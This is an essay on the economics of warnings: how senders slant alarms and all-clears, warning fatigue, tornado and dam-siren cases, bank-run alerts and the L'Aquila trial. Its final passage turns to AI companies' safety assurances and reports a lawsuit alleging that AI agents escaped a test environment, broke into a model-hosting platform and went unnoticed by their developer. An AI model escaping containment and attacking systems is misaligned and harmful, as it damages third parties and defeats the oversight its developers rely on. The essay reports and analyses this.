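On average 45% of residents leave, compared with 37.5% if the service used only warnings strong enough to move everyone. Guo and Shmaya prove that the best rule generally has this nested form, in which each kind of resident leaves for one unbroken range of severities, and the range for more worried residents contains the range for less worried ones.

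The service uses the vague warning for the worst storms. Residents who saw no bad sign think an extreme storm unlikely, so including these storms in the firm warning would hardly raise their estimate of the danger. In the vague warning, the possibility of an extreme storm persuades residents who did see a sign to leave in milder storms as well. Few residents stay behind in the worst storms, because 95% have seen a sign when severity is 0.95.

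A public agency could hardly defend such a rule to the family of someone in that 5%. The rule also depends on people having only two choices, staying or leaving. *Optimal disclosure of information* (2023) notes that nested rules of this type are not always the best in its setting, which allows more than two actions.

Better-informed residents aren't always harder to influence. The government that advised a firm on investment lost influence as the firm's own information improved, but Kolotilin finds that a better-informed receiver may sometimes be easier to influence.

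A sender who doesn't know what evidence people have can try to find out by varying the alarm and watching who acts. Vurankaya and Topcu design a method for this and bound what the sender loses while learning. Halving the bound on average loss per occasion takes about sixteen times as many occasions. An app that sends thousands of messages a day could use the method, but a flood siren sounds too rarely.

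### Audiences that disagree about the base rate

Some people ignore warnings because they never thought the hazard likely. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a sender and receiver who openly disagree about the prior but agree on how likely each signal is in each state. With a flood siren, for example, they would agree on how likely it is to sound if a flood is coming and if one isn't.

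An alarm then multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose an agency puts the chance of a flood at 5%, and a doubting household puts it at 1%. Protection is cheap for the household, so its threshold for acting is 10%. An alarm must multiply the household's odds by 11 to raise them from 1:99 to 1:9. The same alarm raises the agency's odds from 1:19 to 11:19, a chance of about 37%. The doubting household therefore responds to alarms just like a household that shares the agency's prior and has a threshold of 37%. An agency that sees only who acts can't tell whether a household doubts the risk or faces expensive protection, although cheaper storage would help only in the second case.

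Disagreement also gives a sender new ways to gain. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician assigns these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, while the bureaucrat assigns them 10%, 40% and 50%. The bureaucrat's effort starts at 1.7, and the politician expects that a test revealing the true benefit would cut it to 1.1 on average.

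She should instead order a test that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat raises his estimate to 1.83, and if it is, he lowers it to 1.5. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat thinks the chance is only 60%, so he expects his average effort to stay at 1.7. Alonso and Câmara prove that when effort follows the expected benefit, as it does here, and there are at least three possible values, a sender can gain from such a test for almost every pair of priors. A warner whose audience is already more frightened than she is could keep it frightened in the same way.

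Kosterina (2017), in *Persuasion with Unknown Beliefs*, studies a sender who does not know people's priors and prepares for the worst case. Suppose that storms have a severity of at least 1 and that residents leave if they expect a severity of at least 6. The sender knows only that each resident believes there is at least a 50% chance that the severity is 8 or more. The sender's best rule is to sound the alarm for every storm of severity 4 or more, two-thirds of storms of severity 3, and 40% of storms of severity 1.

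If the prior were known, she would sound the alarm for every storm at or above a cut-off and for none below it. Here a cut-off below 4 is too risky. If it were 3, a resident who thought severities of 8 and 3 equally likely would expect 5.5 after an alarm and stay at home. A cut-off of 4 would be safe, but she can do better by also sounding the alarm for some storms below 4. She does so less often the milder the storm, so that a resident with any belief within the limits will still act on an alarm.

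Kosterina shows that the same rule is best for a sender who has to persuade every member of a large group with different priors. The contractor, by contrast, would give up on persuading the reluctant households when they were in a minority. This sender's alarm benefits some residents, but not the most doubtful one.

### Alarming some people for the sake of others

A single siren for everybody alarms some people at times that suit others. Suppose a hospital by the river should start moving patients when the chance of a flood reaches 8%. Even the town's own well-meaning engineer might then sound the siren at a "raised" gauge reading, as the regional agency did for the villages downstream. A household with the same costs as the council would again lose an extra 0.5 a season, this time for the hospital's safety and without being asked.

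Households do worse than that with the contractor's siren, and the ready ones do worst when there are many of them. At a base rate of 5%, any household without a siren loses an average of 5 a season. If 60% are ready, the contractor builds the siren for them, and their average expense remains 5. If only 10% are ready, he has to build it for the reluctant households, and the ready households' average expense falls to 1.25. Guo and Shmaya point out that the sender's problem has the same structure as a monopolist's, whose keenest customers also do better when he needs to sell to the reluctant ones.

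The contractor would prefer to send separate messages. If he knew each household's threshold and could message it privately, he would alert the ready households in half of all seasons and the reluctant ones in one season in eight. On average, 35% of households would act instead of 30%. No household would gain, though, because its alarm would leave it only just willing to act.

It would be hard to keep each group from learning about the other's alerts. Every flood sets off both alarms, so a ready household that learns a reluctant neighbour got no alert knows that no flood is coming. Once neighbours compare alerts, everyone acts only when the reluctant households' alert arrives, and the average falls to 12.5%. If the contractor instead let households choose between the two services, the ready ones would sign up for the stricter one, with the same result.

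*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* proves that a sender who has to let people choose among warning services gains nothing by offering them different messages. The value of each service to a household falls linearly with the household's cost of protection. Each household picks the service worth most to it, so the value households get is a convex function of cost, lying between what they would get with no information and with full information. A single public signal can produce any such curve, and the curve determines how often each household acts.

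When a sender knows each person's threshold, how much she can gain from private messages depends partly on whether she wants people to act together. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, work out her best private messages for a yes-or-no state, both when each person's action is worth more to her as more people act and when it is worth less. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) shows that in the first case, the best private plan can beat the best public one by at most a factor proportional to the number of receivers. Public messages also can't be spoiled by leaks. *Persuasion in Networks* (2024) finds a case, in large networks with two types of receiver, where public signals do at least as well as private ones.

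An honest sender can give different groups different instructions in public. She can tell the hospital to move patients at 8% and households to move furniture at 20%, and nothing goes wrong if each reads the other's instructions. Heatwave advice for the old and the sick works this way, with one public scale that notes who should act at each level.

The argument against secret tailoring weakens when people have more than two options, such as staying, packing and leaving. Kolotilin and colleagues show that their theorem then fails, so a sender could sometimes do better with a menu of different messages than with any single public warning.

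## Why do audiences stop listening to warnings?

Every example so far has assumed that listening to warnings takes no time or money. A real council has to keep someone within earshot of the siren, remember what it means and meet when it sounds. The siren that is best for the contractor saves the town nothing on average, so if following it takes even a little time or money, the council does better to ignore it.

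*Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) makes the same observation about the standard model, and studies a receiver for whom listening takes effort and who can stop at any time. The flood town example shows what a sender has to give up to keep such a receiver's attention.

### The price of attention

Suppose the town pays k each season to follow the siren, whether or not it sounds. The contractor still sounds it before every flood, and adds false alarms until it sounds in a share A of all seasons. The barriers then cost 20 × A a season on average. The council listens only if the barriers and the listening together cost no more than the 5 a season that the town would lose to floods without a siren:

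20A + k ≤ 5, so A ≤ (5 − k)/20

| Cost of listening per season (k) | Share of seasons with an alarm | Chance of flood after an alarm | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 15% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| More than 4 | nobody listens | – | – |

The contractor cuts false alarms so that the town saves enough on barriers to cover k, the cost of listening. When k reaches 4, he has no false alarms left to cut. Even a perfect siren is worth only 4 a season to the town, so if k is higher than that, the council ignores it. This is warning fatigue without any mistaken belief, because the council knows exactly what an alarm would mean and has decided that listening isn't worth the cost.

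People stop listening to warnings sooner when the hazard is rare. If floods came once in a hundred seasons, even a perfect siren would save the town an average of only 0.8 a season, so no siren would be worth listening to if listening cost 1 a season.

The timing of the costs also matters. If listening costs nothing until the siren sounds, and each alarm then costs the council 5 for an emergency meeting and 20 for the barriers, the council will respond only when an alarm means at least a 25% chance of flood. This threshold is the same however rare floods are, so the contractor can still run a siren with a false-alarm ratio of 75% in a town that floods once a century. A siren loud enough to wake people therefore suits a rare hazard better than a bulletin they have to remember to read.

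An audience gains less by listening to a sender who has less information. The regional agency, which sees only the gauge, saves the town 1.7 a season by sounding the siren at "raised or above". If listening costs 2, the agency has to stay silent after three-fifths of the raised readings to keep the town listening. If listening costs more than 2.2, the town wouldn't follow even its own engineer's siren.

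### Listening with half an ear

The council in the table either follows the siren or ignores it, but people can also pay partial attention. Economists call someone rationally inattentive if she decides how much attention to pay by weighing what she would learn against the effort. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Christopher Sims.

Models of this kind often assume that the attention a message takes is proportional to the uncertainty it removes, measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. The answer to whether a flood is coming this season carries only 0.29 bits, because it is nearly always no. A perfect siren removes all of that uncertainty, while the contractor's removes about 0.11 bits. The perfect siren takes almost three times as much attention, but only it is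 worth following, because the contractor's siren saves the town nothing.

*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) uses a simpler version, in which the receiver chooses how likely she is to take in the message, and a higher probability costs more. Suppose the council follows the siren in a share e of seasons, at a cost of m × e². Following it half the time costs a quarter as much as always following it. If the siren saves the town V in each season the council follows it, the council's best choice is e = V/(2m), up to a maximum of 1. The contractor has to choose between sounding more alarms and having the council follow a larger share of them.

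| Cost of full attention (m) | False-alarm ratio | Share of seasons in which the council listens | Seasons with barriers up, out of 1,000 | Town's average expense, including attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 250 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% | 200 | 4.5 |
| 1.25 | 60% | 100% | 125 | 3.75 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 50% | 63 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 60% | 25% | 31 | 4.7 |

The town now gains something, because the last few seasons of attention take the most effort. To get full attention, the contractor has to make the siren worth twice the total effort of listening, and the town keeps the difference. The town does best when listening takes moderate effort. If it takes none, the contractor has no reason to be more accurate, and if it takes a great deal, the council misses most of the alarms. Matysková and Montes describe a similar pattern in a 2020 paper by Wei. When attention is easy for Wei's receiver,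 she takes in almost anything, so the sender tells her very little of use.

Dall'Ara finds that a small attention cost makes the sender reveal more in a setting much like the skippers' harbour, where people's thresholds differ. He also shows that the people most likely to listen are those whose action threshold is close to the base rate, because they are the least sure what to do without the information and so gain the most from it. With a perfect siren and a 5% base rate, a household with a threshold of 5% gains 4.75 a season. One with a threshold of 60% gains only 2, because protection is so expensive for it. One with a threshold of 1% gains 0.95, because it would otherwise protect itself every season for 1, so some of the most careful people may ignore the siren.

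Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, use the measure based on uncertainty. They consider a seller who wants people to buy whether or not the product is good. If the product can only be good or bad, the seller should give more information than he would if attention took no effort. The contractor's problem has the same form. In *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2021), they explain that the obedience condition is no longer enough. A sender can't just recommend an action, because the receiver will sometimes ignore the recommendation.

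A sender doesn't always become more helpful when attention takes effort. Bloedel and Segal find that if a hazard has many levels of severity, a sender who disagrees with the receiver may give detailed information about the cases they disagree on to distract her. She then makes more mistakes, some of them in the sender's favour. They also find that disclosure tends to be more informative when attention takes more effort, but the receiver may take in less of it and end up knowing less.

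An honest sender can also have a reason to leave things out. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study a sender who wants the receiver to decide well but ignores the effort she spends paying attention. Telling her everything is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue. With several issues, the sender can sometimes do better by withholding information about one so that the receiver attends to another. Whether the town will flood is a single yes-or-no issue, so its engineer should tell the council everything. A daily bulletin on floods, landslides and high winds might work better with less detail.

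Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* gives more specific advice for a single decision that can be more or less clear-cut. The sender should simply recommend the right action when it is obvious and save the detail for closer calls, so that the receiver spends her attention on those. The sender must commit to this policy in advance, even though both sides want the same thing. Without that commitment, the sender will exaggerate to get more attention, and the receiver will learn at most which action is better.

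### Receivers who check for themselves

Someone who doesn't trust an alarm can also check it herself. Suppose the council can pay an inspector 10 to go upriver and find out for certain whether a flood is coming. If the chance of a flood after an alarm is q, putting up the barriers at once costs 20, while sending the inspector first costs 10 + 20q on average. The council will send him unless q is at least 50%.

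An inspector would expose every false alarm, and the contractor would lose his fee. The contractor therefore cuts back his false alarms until an alarm is right half the time. The council never hires the inspector, but the possibility of hiring him lowers the town's average expense from 5 to 2. If the inspector charged 5, only one alarm in four would be false. If he charged 16 or more, the possibility of hiring him would make no difference.

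Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, prove that in a wide range of settings the sender chooses a rule that leaves the receiver no reason to do her own research, because he can always provide whatever she would have found out. In their model, the receiver benefits from being able to do research when there are two possible states and two actions. The sender can only lose from her being able to do it.

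When the receiver has more actions to choose from, being able to do research can hurt her. Matysková and Montes consider a receiver who reacts more strongly to news than the sender would like. The sender blurs his information to keep her from extreme choices. If research becomes easier for her, a clear message could lead her to find out more and react even more strongly, so he blurs it further. She then does no research, learns less and ends up worse off.

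In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) claim that public messages become less informative when facts are easier to check, even without such a difference in temperament. In their model, a large audience hears one message. Each person wants their response, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match the truth, and can check the facts with some effort. The sender wants the average response to be somewhat higher than the truth, and can withhold hard evidence but not forge it. They argue that bold claims prompt people to check, so the sender becomes vaguer when checking gets easier. They add that if the sender could forge evidence, easier checking could instead make her more precise.

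This explanation doesn't fit their formula, in which a person who thinks the hazard has probability μ gains μ(1 − μ) from checking. That gain is largest when μ is 50% and zero when she is certain, so a vague message should lead to more checks than a bold one. The result may hold for another reason, but it needs a clearer argument before it can count as an exception to what Matysková and Montes found.

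### False alarms and tornado deaths

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false, which makes them a good place to look for warning fatigue. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied tornadoes across the country between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

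These effects are large, but the study measured casualties, not whether people took shelter. An area where tornadoes are hard to forecast may have many false alarms and also warnings that are less useful in other ways. Simmons and Sutter controlled for many differences between tornadoes, but they couldn't completely rule out this explanation.

Surveys come closer to measuring behaviour, but they disagree. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021) summarize the main ones in *Socio-meteorology*. Trainor and colleagues (2015) interviewed people by telephone and found that their responses to warnings were related to the actual false-alarm ratio but not to the ratio they perceived. Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people online in the southeastern states and found no link between the actual ratio and responses, but people who thought more warnings were false were more likely to protect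 themselves. In contrast, Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that the odds of taking shelter among 640 undergraduates fell by nearly 1% for every 1% increase in the perceived ratio. At that rate, a student who thinks 75% of warnings are false has odds of taking shelter about a fifth lower than one who thinks 50% are.

Part of the trouble is that people don't know the false alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues found that the actual ratio didn't predict the perceived one, and that people defined false alarms very differently. A forecaster counts a warning as correct if a tornado touches down in the warned area, even though it will miss nearly every house there. A family that saw no damage may remember that warning as false, while a family that saw a wrecked barn down the road may remember it as a close call and take the next warning more seriously. This could explain Lim and colleagues'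 odd result, if some people who reported many false alarms were really reporting many close calls.

The model of costly listening assumes that people know how often alarms are false and respond to that knowledge. Trainor and colleagues' results don't fit it well, since the actual false alarm ratio mattered but people's beliefs about it didn't. The size of Simmons and Sutter's effect is also hard to explain by calculation alone. Sheltering from a tornado takes little time and may save a life. If the ratio fell from 75% to 60%, each warning would be 1.6 times as likely to be correct, but that should change the decision only of people who were already close to their threshold for sheltering.

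Results are also mixed in the laboratory, where researchers control the false alarm ratio. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to treat a town's roads with salt brine based on a forecast. Sawada and colleagues report that the effect of false alarms in that experiment was too small to suggest that reducing them would improve compliance much. A 2023 experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in the magazine Nautilus, gave people ten seasonal forecasts and points to spend on protection. People who got many false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not they had a warning, because they had stopped trusting the all-clear.

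### Calculation or habit?

The people in that experiment may have been reasoning correctly, since they should infer less danger from an alarm that is often wrong and more from an unreliable all-clear. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) applies this reasoning to a model in which an authority with an imperfect detector decides whether to order an evacuation, and people decide whether to obey. With the flood town's base rate of 5% and action threshold of 20%, people obey an order based on a detector that is right 90% of the time. If the detector is right only 80% of the time, an order means a 17% chance of a real threat, so everyone stays, even though nobody is careless or tired of warnings. The authority can restore obedience by buying a better detector, and the paper's results also favour announcing drills in advance.

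Habituation is a different process, in which the response to something that keeps happening fades, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. It doesn't depend on any judgement about whether the signal is worth following, and the theory of persuasion doesn't include it. A council that believed the contractor's promise of no more false alarms would listen again the next day, but a habituated council might not, at least until the siren had been quiet for some time or sounded different.

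False alarms can also teach people about the warner. Bolton and Katok's players, for example, grew less willing to follow bare advice with each wrong forecast. Someone who already knows the alarm rule learns nothing from a false alarm the rule led her to expect, so her response should fade only through habituation. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks, and found that each cancelled threat made the warnings less credible. His subjects didn't know how often the threats would be real, so they may have been sensibly learning to trust the warnings less.

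Sawada and colleagues simulate a town whose trust in its flood warnings rises after each correct alarm and falls after each false alarm or missed flood. Trust and the memory of past floods determine how well the town prepares. In one run, a string of false alarms over ten years lowered trust so much that a later flood did more damage than it otherwise would have, even though forecasters had correctly warned of it. Even if protection costs nothing, forecasters in this model should avoid issuing too many alarms, because each false one increases the damage from the next flood. The effect is strongest where floods are rare, because people have few chances to see a warning come true.

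Trust in this model depends on the count of successes and failures, not on whether the warnings are worth obeying. Suppose the flood town's engineer follows the rule that is best for the town, and over 1,000 seasons the siren gives 40 correct alarms, 50 false ones and 10 missed floods. If each success raises trust as much as each failure lowers it, the town slowly loses trust in the siren, even though it is the best the gauge allows. The tornado studies have not settled whether real people count this way. *False Alarms and Near Misses* advises warners to explain each false alarm, and reports that people who understand why it happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. This would make sense for people who reason about a warner's reliability, but an explanation would do little for someone who had stopped noticing the siren.

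### Eight false sirens in Carnation

Carnation is a farming town of just over 2,000 people in Washington State, downstream of a dam that the city of Seattle owns. If the dam failed, a wave about nine metres high could reach the town. Seattle tested the siren every Wednesday at noon, so residents knew they could ignore it then and had to run for high ground at any other time. On a Tuesday in July 2020, a crew working on the system set it off by accident. The siren sounded for more than 40 minutes, a recorded voice said the dam had failed, and people jammed the roads out of town.

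Nautilus reports eight false alarms in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site to wait for residents, and he says nobody came. Collienne Becker, who tried to flee in 2020 and got stuck behind a jackknifed trailer, said that if the siren sounded again, she would wait to find out whether it was real.

The siren's false alarms came from faults and accidents, not from a deliberately low threshold, but they still made it weaker evidence that the dam had failed. Suppose the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year (an invented figure). With two false alarms a year, the chance that the dam has failed when the siren sounds is about 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that leaving takes two hours, and that a resident with 30 years left to live would certainly drown if she stayed and the dam had failed. Leaving then saves her about 13 hours of life on average, so she should still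 go.

By that reasoning, staying at home was a mistake, although waiting to check may not have been. Residents had up to an hour to get out, and checking online takes a few minutes. Becker first heard that the 2020 alarm was false from a driver who had seen a Facebook post. But if everyone waits to see what the neighbours do, nobody will move in the first few minutes of a real failure.

The false alarms also made the siren harder to live with. Becker began leaving town every Wednesday to avoid the test. One resident on the autism spectrum sets a timer for two minutes before the test to prepare himself. In the flood town model, the false alarms both lowered the value of each alarm and raised k, the burden of listening. The model treats k as fixed, so it understates the harm that frightening false alarms can do.

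People can easily turn off emergency alerts on their phones. American authorities sent more than 84,000 of them in the alert system's first decade. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the State University of New York at Albany, told Nautilus that people who get too many alerts about missing persons may turn alerts off and then miss one about a deadly tornado.

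## When does a sender gain by reassuring people?

The contractor, the lifeboat service and the regional agency all wanted more protection than their audiences did, but other senders want less. A resort loses guests when people hear about a flood, and a government may fear that a warning will do more damage than the hazard.

### The all-clear rule

Suppose the flood town's climate turns wetter and floods now come in 30% of seasons. The council's action threshold is still 20%, so it puts up the barriers every season unless someone convinces it that the chance of a flood is 20% or less. The barriers cut the riverside hotels off from the water, so the hoteliers' association, which has taken over the siren, wants them kept in the shed. Like the contractor, the association knows for certain whether a flood is coming and must follow the rule it announces.

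The hoteliers benefit from the all-clear. The council will leave the barriers in the shed when it hears one only if no more than 20% of all-clears are followed by floods. Out of 1,000 seasons, 700 are safe, and the association gives the all-clear in all of them. These must make up at least 80% of all-clears, so the association can give up to 875 in total. It therefore also gives the all-clear before 175 of the 300 floods, or 58%, and sounds the alarm before the other 125.

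With p for the base rate, q for the action threshold and y for the share of dangerous seasons that get an all-clear, the council's condition is

py / (py + (1 − p)) ≤ q

and the largest share it will tolerate is

y = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

For the wetter town this is (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.80), or 58%. The formula is the reciprocal of the one for the contractor's false-alarm rate. The council hears the all-clear in (1 − p)/(1 − q) of seasons, or 87.5%.

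The alarm never sounds in a safe season. A false alarm would put up barriers that the hoteliers don't want, and it would make the all-clear less believable, because a smaller share of all-clears would come in safe seasons.

| | Contractor, floods in 5% of seasons | Hoteliers, floods in 30% of seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in 1,000 seasons | 250 | 125 |
| Share of floods with no alarm | 0% | 58% |
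| False-alarm rate | 21% | 0% |
| False-alarm ratio | 80% | 0% |
| Share of all-clears that a flood follows | 0% | 20% |
| Town's average expense per season | 5 | 20 |
| The same with no siren | 5 | 20 |
| The same with a perfect siren | 1 | 6 |

A reassuring sender has many misses and few false alarms, the opposite of an alarming sender. The hoteliers' siren saves the town nothing, because the 175 unprotected floods cost exactly as much as the town saves by not putting up its barriers. A council that judged the siren only by its alarms would still think it flawless.

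The hoteliers could keep quiet in the drier town, as the contractor could in the wetter one, so each needs the siren only in the other town. To guess which way a sender would slant a warning, we therefore need to know what the audience would do without one.

Like the contractor, the hoteliers' association needs to be held to its rule. Otherwise it would give the all-clear every season, the council would ignore it, and the barriers would go up in all 1,000 seasons. The association has to raise the 125 true alarms for the council to believe its all-clears.

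A reassuring sender who has only a forecast will raise some false alarms. Suppose the same harbour master, who closes the port when the chance of a storm is above 30%, works on a stormier coast where each morning's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80%. Without advice she would close the port every day. A fish-packing company that wants the boats at sea runs the forecast office. It can give the all-clear for every forecast below 60%, because the chance of a storm on those days averages 30%.

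| | Straight warner | Reassuring warner |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds when the forecast is above | 30% | 60% |
| Share of days with an alarm | 62.5% | 25% |
| False-alarm ratio | 45% | 30% |
| Share of storms with no alarm | 14% | 56% |
| Harbour's average expense per day | 24.4 | 30 |

The company's alarms are right more often than the straight warner's, and it misses four times as many storms.

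### When an alarm causes the harm

The hoteliers and the packing company act in their own interest. There is a better case for holding back an alarm when people's reactions to it could cause the harm. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it can't repay everyone at once. If enough creditors expect the others to withdraw, they all do, and the bank fails even though its finances were sound. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, call this a panic, to distinguish it from a failure that weak finances make unavoidable.

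A warning about a bank can cause the failure it warns of, and someone who checked the record afterwards would count it as a correct alarm. A flood warning has no such effect, because the river rises just as high whether or not people leave.

Since the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors have published the results of stress tests, which estimate whether each bank would survive a bad shock. In an earlier version of their paper, Basak and Zhou (2022) point to work by Goldstein and Leitner (2018) on how such disclosure can help banks of unequal quality raise money. Raising money is difficult when there is adverse selection, meaning that investors can't tell good banks from bad ones and so hold back from all of them.

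An example with the hoteliers' numbers shows how a test can help. A supervisor examines 100 banks and finds that 70 are sound and 30 are weak. Investors will lend only to a bank that is at least 80% likely to be sound. If she publishes nothing, investors consider each bank 70% likely to be sound, so none can borrow. If she publishes everything, the 70 sound banks can borrow. If she passes the sound banks and 17 of the weak ones, a bank that passes is 80.5% likely to be sound, so 87 banks can borrow and 13 fail.

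Whether a generous test is good for the public depends on what happens when a weak bank can't borrow. If the bank would close in an orderly way, the test only moves losses on to the investors who trusted the result. If its collapse would bring down sound banks too, keeping it open may be worth more to the public than those losses. Either way, the supervisor has to fail some banks, since investors would learn nothing from a test that every bank passed.

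### An alert whose silence reassures

Basak and Zhou propose a "timely disaster alert" as another way to stop a run, besides passing weak banks. Suppose a bank can survive withdrawals by up to 30% of its creditors, and a rumour spreads that it is in trouble. The supervisor announces that tomorrow morning she will sound an alert if the bank is bound to fail, given its finances and the withdrawals up to then. If she sounds no alert, the bank will survive as long as nobody else withdraws.

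The argument that the supervisor's alert policy stops the run starts from the fact that waiting until tomorrow costs a creditor a little. Anyone who means to withdraw whatever the supervisor announces should therefore do it today, so everyone who waits must be planning to stay if there is no alert.

The supervisor's silence is therefore reliable. If 20% of creditors withdraw today, she can see that the bank can survive this, so she sounds no alert. The other 80% have all waited, so they stay.

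The remaining reason to leave today is that the bank might collapse overnight, before the alert. A creditor who gets out before a collapse does much better than one who is waiting. But the trouble that would bring the bank down, such as a wave of bad loans, will come at an uncertain date, and the sooner the alert is due, the less likely the trouble is to come first. If the alert is due soon enough, every creditor does better to wait, whatever rumour she has heard and whatever she thinks the others will do. Nobody then runs on a sound bank, and the supervisor never has to issue an alert for one.

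In earlier models, the supervisor speaks once and creditors then decide. If she has to prepare for the worst response to whatever she publishes, creditors will run on some solvent banks even under her best policy. She does better by scheduling the disclosure for later and basing it partly on what creditors do in the meantime. Basak and Zhou add that this policy is still optimal even if the supervisor can't commit to it.

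Unlike the hoteliers' siren, the alert is fully informative, because it sounds whenever the bank is going to fail and at no other time. So the danger of panic doesn't by itself justify withholding information from people, at least where a prompt and accurate alert is possible.

Real systems often don't meet those conditions. Basak and Zhou compare their alert to stress tests and to the debt assessments that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank publish for governments, but note that many such systems may ignore how the market has already reacted. If an alert ignores those reactions, creditors may not wait for it. The result also fails when creditors have to move in a fixed order, as they do when a bank's debts fall due on different dates, because each creditor then has to worry about those who move after her. The supervisor in the model also knows exactly how much strain the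 bank can take, while a stress test can only estimate it.

### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian town of L'Aquila for months when a commission of experts met there to assess the danger. Days later, on 6 April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. The authorities had given no alarm, but they were later taken to court for reassuring residents.

The most damaging statement came from Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection department. In a television interview recorded before the experts met, he called the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. But small tremors do not use up the energy of a large earthquake. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about a thousand times as much energy as a magnitude 4.3 one, and a run of small earthquakes makes a large one slightly more likely in the short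 term, which is why Japan issues its advisories.

Franco Barberi, one of the scientists, asked the others at the meeting what they thought of the energy idea, and none replied, according to the prosecutor's account in Mirtesen's *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, a reposted news report. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, told the appeal court that the scientists were "an official commission", not "four mates in a bar". The defence answered that the civil protection officials at the meeting were responsible for talking to the public.

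Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports that prosecutors argued De Bernardinis's statements persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, and that more people died in collapsed buildings as a result. In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

On appeal, three judges cleared the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). Relatives of the dead and other residents were furious, and some shouted outside the courtroom that the state had acquitted itself, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes a year later.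 Lucy Jones, a science adviser at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that convicting only the man who had publicly downplayed the risk seemed appropriate.

The all-clear model explains part of this. A sender can gain by reassuring people who would otherwise protect themselves, and if the prosecutors were right, some residents would have slept outside if they hadn't been reassured. An official could also have decent reasons to want people to stay at home. People can't sleep in their cars for months, and most runs of small tremors end without a large earthquake, so an all-clear would usually have turned out right.

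In other ways the case doesn't fit the model. Nobody had announced a rule for when the department would reassure people and when it would alarm them. The theory predicts that residents would have ignored the message if they thought officials would say the same thing whatever the evidence. On the prosecution's account, they believed it, probably because it seemed to come from the experts. They also heard a false reason for it, whereas a sender in the model can only choose how coarsely to describe what he knows. The courts didn't have to decide whether anyone wanted residents to stay indoors, because the charge was negligence. One missed earthquake also can't show whether a sender accepts misses as a matter of policy.

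The trial may have affected others who issue warnings more than the department's own conduct did. An expert who faces prison for missing an earthquake but no penalty for a false alarm has a reason to warn on weak evidence. The final rulings weakened that incentive, because the courts punished a public reassurance and cleared the scientists who had failed to warn. An expert can avoid punishment under such rulings by saying nothing, which leaves the public no better informed.

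### Assurances about AI

A company that develops advanced AI can be in the same position as the hoteliers. If its customers or regulators would otherwise insist on expensive precautions, it gains by convincing them that its systems are under control. For example, a report that a model has not reached a capability threshold works as an all-clear.

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) uses the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to classify the ways a company can hide risks. A company can influence what research gets done, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging a risk.

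Persuasion theory explains fairly well how a sender gains by choosing what to investigate, as the prosecutor did, or which results to publish, as the contractor did with its gauge records. It explains little about trust, because it assumes that receivers already give each piece of evidence its proper weight. Avoiding acknowledgement of a danger is even harder to model, because a company that never looks into the danger has nothing to hide when someone asks.

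Ezell and Bucknall argue that AI companies may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort information about risk. These incentives are a reason to check a company's assurances, but they don't show that any particular assurance is false. They propose remedies that include outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers, limits on confidentiality and changes to liability law.

California is now testing the liability route. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the platform. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested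 them in secure environments, and that these statements were misleading. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

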